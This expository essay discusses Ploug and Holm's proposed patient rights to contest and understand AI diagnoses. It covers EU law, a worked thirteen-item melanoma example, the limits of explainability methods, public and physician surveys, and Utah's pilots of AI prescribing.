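The European Union's AI Act instead regulates by risk, sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and placing duties on those who make or use them. In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three co-authors criticised it in a commentary for the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's press release on the commentary, *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, they argued that the Act overlooks individual patients' preferences and the systemic and long-term effects of AI, and that it leaves patients without power in the regulatory process.

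The 2023 paper gives three reasons for these complaints. A regulator sets one threshold for everybody, while patients differ in which risks they accept. It assesses a product before hospitals use it, when nobody can predict how much doctors will come to depend on it, especially once several systems interact. And it decides which risks are acceptable without asking the people who bear them, which Ploug and Holm call paternalistic.

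The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, not in 2025 as the press release says. Its main duties for medical AI still do not apply in December 2026. An amending law postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). High-risk AI in regulated products now has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists medical devices among these products. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

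Existing EU law on medical devices covers some of the gap, but it applies only to tools that companies market for a medical purpose, and it puts duties on manufacturers, not health professionals, as *From Bench to Bedside* notes. Even when the AI Act applies in full, it will not give patients a right to refuse automated medical decisions, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024). EU data protection law does give people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, but that right may not cover decision support, where a professional makes the final decision.

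The commentary proposes that patients should have rights to request an explanation, give or withdraw consent, get a second opinion, and refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent. The last of these rights would apply, for instance, if a health service searched people's public posts for signs of depression. In Basel, Holm also listed rights to know that AI has been involved, to contest its advice effectively, and to receive "human only" care.

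There is still a good case for regulating by risk. No single patient could have detected from her own case that the algorithm was passing over Black patients, so she would have had no particular reason to seek a second opinion. A regulator, however, can require developers to compare results across thousands of people. Rights are also most useful to people who are able to exercise them, and patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on professional judgement, according to Bar-Ilan University's account of *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming paper on AI regulation in medicine. Asking patients for consent can also shift responsibility onto them, a worry one respondent raised in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey.

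Ploug and Holm accept much of this. They say risk-based regulation is necessary, partly because it relieves individuals of some of the burden of protecting themselves, but they want to add rights to it. Their case for adding rights is most convincing where patients disagree about values. Two women with the same mammogram may disagree about whether to risk an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer, and a regulator cannot set one threshold that suits both.

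## Contesting and explaining an AI diagnosis

Ploug and Holm have worked out one of the patient rights they propose, the right to contest an AI diagnosis, in particular detail. This right is also their answer to a dispute about explainability, the degree to which someone can explain a system's output to a given person for a given purpose. Most AI ethics guidelines ask for something like explainability, but they disagree about what it requires.

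In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm propose that patients should get enough information to challenge an AI diagnosis, a standard they call effective contestability. They place it between two extremes. A hospital could tell a patient only that a machine reached the diagnosis from her health data, or it could show her why the diagnosis is the best scientific explanation of all her symptoms.

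### The right in EU law

They take this standard from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and Article 22 lets them contest some of those decisions. Ploug and Holm read these rights together, so that information is meaningful if it helps someone contest the decision, since a right only to say "I disagree" would be empty.

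The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, later took a similar view in a case about credit. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must explain the decision so that the customer can understand and challenge it. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may help to say how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

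Patients' legal position is weaker, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover decision support. European data protection authorities say that a decision falls outside Article 22 only if a human is meaningfully involved. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a doctor who can reject a skin-cancer tool's suggestion but trusts the tool too much may not meet this standard. The AI Act's own right to an explanation excludes medical devices. For most decision support, then, Ploug and Holm are describing a right that patients ought to have but probably can't yet enforce.

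### Thirteen pieces of information about a mole

Ploug and Holm think a patient should be able to contest how the AI system used her data, whether it is biased, how well it performs, and how the hospital divided the work between software and staff. They base this on her interests in privacy and in avoiding discrimination and harm.

Suppose a woman with dark skin has a mole on her calf. A nurse photographs it, and software classifies it as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with a probability of 80%. A dermatologist agrees and recommends surgery. The table lists the thirteen items of information that Ploug and Holm require, with invented answers for this case.

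| What she may contest | What the hospital must be able to tell her | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. Types of personal data used | A photograph, her age and a note that the mole has grown |
| | 2. Sources of the data | The clinic's camera and her family doctor's records |
| Bias | 3. Training data | 40,000 photographs, half of them melanomas, mostly on light skin |
| | 4. Who labelled the training data | Dermatologists, from the photographs alone |
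| | 5. Tests for bias | By sex and age, but not skin colour |
| Performance | 6. How well the system performs | It finds 92% of melanomas and wrongly flags 15% of harmless moles |
| | 7. How developers measured this | On 2,000 photographs from two other hospitals |
| | 8. Key indicators | Uneven colour, an irregular edge and recent growth |
| | 9. Alternatives and their probabilities | Harmless mole 15%, harmless wart-like growth 5% |
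| | 10. What would lead to reconsideration | Evidence that the mole has not grown, or a tissue sample without cancer |
| Division of labour | 11. The AI's role | It classified the mole |
| | 12. The staff's role | A nurse took the photograph and a dermatologist confirmed the result |
| | 13. Who is responsible | The dermatologist |

If the note about growth concerns a different mole, the patient can ask the clinic to correct it and run the software again. She can also point out that nobody tested the software for bias by skin colour, which matters because skin-cancer tools may work less well for Black patients if the training data included too few of them. Once a patient has made a plausible general case like this, Ploug and Holm would in some cases give her a right to have her own result investigated. The clinic could, for example, alter the skin tone in the photograph and see whether the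 diagnosis changes.

The training data may also make the 80% figure too high. Half the training photographs showed melanomas, but perhaps only one in twenty moles photographed at this clinic is a melanoma. If 80% is right for the training mix, melanomas outnumber harmless growths by four to one among training photographs that look like hers. But harmless growths are 19 times as common as melanomas at the clinic, so the odds become 4 to 19 and her chance of melanoma is only about 17%. Few patients would work this out, so Ploug and Holm want hospitals to train staff to provide the information and help patients judge whether they have grounds to object.

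They think hospitals only have to tell every patient that AI gave advice and have the rest of the thirteen items ready for anyone who objects, since most patients will probably accept their doctor's explanation.

Ploug and Holm are much less specific about what happens after the patient objects, such as who decides whether she is right. Their later proposal for a second opinion partly fills this gap. If the diagnosis concerns a mole, a pathologist can examine the tissue under a microscope, and the result usually matters more than any argument about the software. The thirteen items would be more useful for diagnoses that no such test can confirm, including many in psychiatry.

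### Double standards and accuracy

Critics say explainability requirements hold software to a higher standard than doctors, who can also be biased and cannot fully reconstruct their own reasoning. Ploug and Holm agree about doctors, and conclude that patients should be able to contest doctors' diagnoses too. Patients would need different information to do this, since it makes no sense to ask for a dermatologist's training data, but Ploug and Holm don't list what doctors should disclose. Their reply removes the double standard in principle, but it would remain in practice, because a hospital that adopted the thirteen items would have to disclose the software's error rate and not the dermatologist's.

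The other common objection is that explainability makes AI less accurate. That might be true if "explainable" meant that a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, because some of the most accurate systems are too complex for that. Contestability requires much less. Most of the thirteen items are facts about how developers built and tested the system or how the hospital uses it, and collecting them costs money but doesn't change the diagnosis.

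This reply mostly succeeds, but the key indicators (item 8) are harder to supply than Ploug and Holm suggest. A neural network, the typical opaque system, does not output reasons with its answer. Someone has to extract them with a separate method, and Ploug and Holm later wrote about how much those methods leave out.

### What a heat map cannot tell a patient

Ploug and Holm's later paper, *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), starts from the philosopher John Passmore's 1962 argument that whether something counts as an explanation depends on what the person asking already knows and wants to find out. If an adult asks why Jones died, "all men are mortal" explains nothing. But "you smoked heavily for decades" may be a good explanation for a patient who asks why he has lung cancer, even though a biologist could add a lot about mutations.

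A complete account of a neural network would trace the numbers through every layer, which would be useless to a patient. Researchers have developed simpler methods:

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes the input many times and records what happens to the output. With the mole, it could hide random patches in hundreds of copies of the photograph, then fit a simple formula that gives each patch a weight. If the probability of melanoma tends to fall sharply in copies that hide the lower edge, that edge gets a large weight.
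- Relevance propagation starts from a neural network's answer and works backwards through the layers, scoring how much each input contributed compared with a neutral state.
- Heat maps colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the result.

A heat map might show that the mole's lower edge affected the diagnosis, but not whether the software reacted to its shape, its colour or a hair lying across it. The dermatologist then has to put this explanation into ordinary language for the patient, which simplifies it further.

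Ploug and Holm also say that these methods explain how a system classifies cases in general, not why it gave a particular answer. This is overstated, because people normally use LIME and heat maps to explain individual results. Their more convincing point is that most AI systems classify the data directly, without comparing diagnoses as a doctor would, so the methods often fail to show why the answer was melanoma and not a harmless mole.

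Patients can reasonably ask about many things besides the software's calculations. Ploug and Holm imagine them asking who developed the AI, whether the developer has a conflict of interest, and why the doctor followed its advice. A patient who doubts the diagnosis needs to know how accurate the advice is and why her doctor relied on it. If she is surprised, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis, she needs to hear the reasons against the one she expected. If she suspects that something went wrong, she may need a way to contest the result more than she needs an explanation. Ploug and Holm conclude that doctors should find out what puzzles a patient before explaining anything, and that medical training should cover this as well as the technology.

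The questions are plausible, but they come from two philosophers thinking about patients rather than from interviews. The argument also applies better to systems that sort cases into categories than to chatbots. A chatbot can fluently answer "why not a harmless mole?", but its answer may not describe how it reached the diagnosis.

### Accuracy before explanation

The American philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explainability. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works, he pointed out, and rigorous testing is frequently more reliable than theories about why it works. If people choose a less accurate system because they can understand it, some patients will suffer or die avoidably.

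Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this dispute and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Blackman and Veerapen mostly agree with London, as long as a human makes the decision. One of their arguments is that explainable systems are a subset of all systems, so the best explainable system cannot be more accurate than the best system overall. This is true, but a hospital chooses from a handful of products, and the most accurate of those may well be explainable.

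Critics reply that a system that was accurate in a trial may be less accurate at another hospital. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They answer that this calls for better data and open testing, and that an explanation would not have solved the lighting problem.

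A pneumonia case is harder for London to answer. A model had learned that asthma protects patients from severe pneumonia, when in fact hospitals were giving asthmatic patients more intensive care. London replies that even a simple system with fuller treatment data would have learned that asthma is dangerous. That may be right, but someone first has to notice that the data are incomplete, and an explanation can help with that.

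London's view conflicts less with contestability than with explainability in the narrow sense, because the items on performance and testing are the evidence he thinks doctors should rely on. But accuracy is an average, and the woman with the mole wants to know whether she is one of the exceptions. She can learn more about that from a mistake in her own record than from the system's overall score.

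### What Danes and British doctors say they want

Holm has also studied what the public wants from medical AI. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby et al., 2021), which he co-wrote, reports a conjoint survey, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The team chose six features after two focus groups and invited 1,678 Danes, of whom 1,027 completed the survey. Each respondent chose twelve times among three hypothetical AI systems and could reject all three.

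Whether a physician or the system was responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight. Explanation accounted for 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%. Whether the AI diagnosed or planned treatment accounted for 3.0%, and the severity of the disease 1.5%.

Performance probably scored so low because a feature's weight depends on the gap between its best and worst versions, and even the worst system in the survey was as good as a doctor. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including systems worse than doctors would likely have changed the result. The survey suggests that once AI matches doctors, Danes would give up some extra accuracy for an explanation. It does not show that they would accept a system that misses more cancers than a doctor does in exchange for a good explanation.

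The next survey, reported in *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (Holm and Ploug, 2023), supports this reading. In December 2021, Holm and Ploug asked 643 Danes about decisions ranging from medical diagnosis to parking tickets. Respondents rated five protections from 1 ("completely agree" that it is important) to 5. For medical diagnosis, the average ratings were 1.36 for having a human responsible, 1.49 for having a human who can explain the decision, and 1.57 for performance at least as good as a human's. Performance was therefore rated almost as important as explanation when it meant at least matching humans. Even for parking tickets, having a human responsible averaged 1.90. But respondents could rate every protection as important, because the survey didn't make them choose between the protections.

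Warrington and Holm (2024), in *Healthcare ethics and artificial intelligence*, surveyed British doctors between January and March 2024 and got 211 eligible responses. Of these respondents, 88% thought AI should always be able to explain its decisions, 72% opposed letting it make even simple decisions about patients without a doctor, and 89% supported a right to contest AI advice and seek a second opinion. That question combined two rights, so it is unclear how many would support a right to contest alone.

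Of the doctors who said yes, 96% wanted the second opinion to come from a human rather than another AI, which goes against Holm and Ploug's suggestion. The doctors may have been protecting their profession, or they may have doubted that a second system would be independent. The sample was small, and it was self-selected because the survey spread through social media and professional bodies. Nearly a third of respondents were recently qualified foundation doctors.

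In June 2025 the Royal College of Physicians surveyed its British members about AI. More were worried about error (73%) than about legal liability (54%) or explainability (47%), and 70% supported using AI widely in the National Health Service. Only about 3% of those invited answered, so the exact figures mean little. Of 305 doctors who answered a question about the tools they used, 69% said they used ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot through personal accounts for clinical questions. This is a problem for contestability, because a hospital can hardly supply thirteen items of information about a system if it doesn't know its doctors are using it.

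Some evidence on public attitudes also counts against Holm's view. Blackman and Veerapen cite a study in which people trusted accurate medical AI more than AI they could understand.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement close to the one that Danes in the 2021 survey liked least. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of skin treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Other pilots could also end in care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

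Acne is a good place to start because a skin cream is much less risky than a cancer diagnosis. That may not reassure the public, since the severity of the disease hardly affected Danes' choices in the 2021 survey. But the Danish results may not apply in Utah, where people choose to sign up for the service at $4.99 a month. How many sign up and stay will be better evidence than survey answers about hypothetical systems.

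It is also unclear who is responsible when such a system makes a mistake. Utah already allowed another company, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions with AI. State officials waived the rules against this, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said that courts had not yet worked out whether the company is liable as a prescribing doctor would be. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

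On 24 November Utah's AI office published draft legislation that would hold the company accountable as a provider, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The Danish survey offered only a responsible physician or a responsible system, so it cannot show whether people would accept a responsible company. A company might satisfy people who mainly want someone to hold to account, but not those who want someone with medical judgement to look at their case before they get a prescription.
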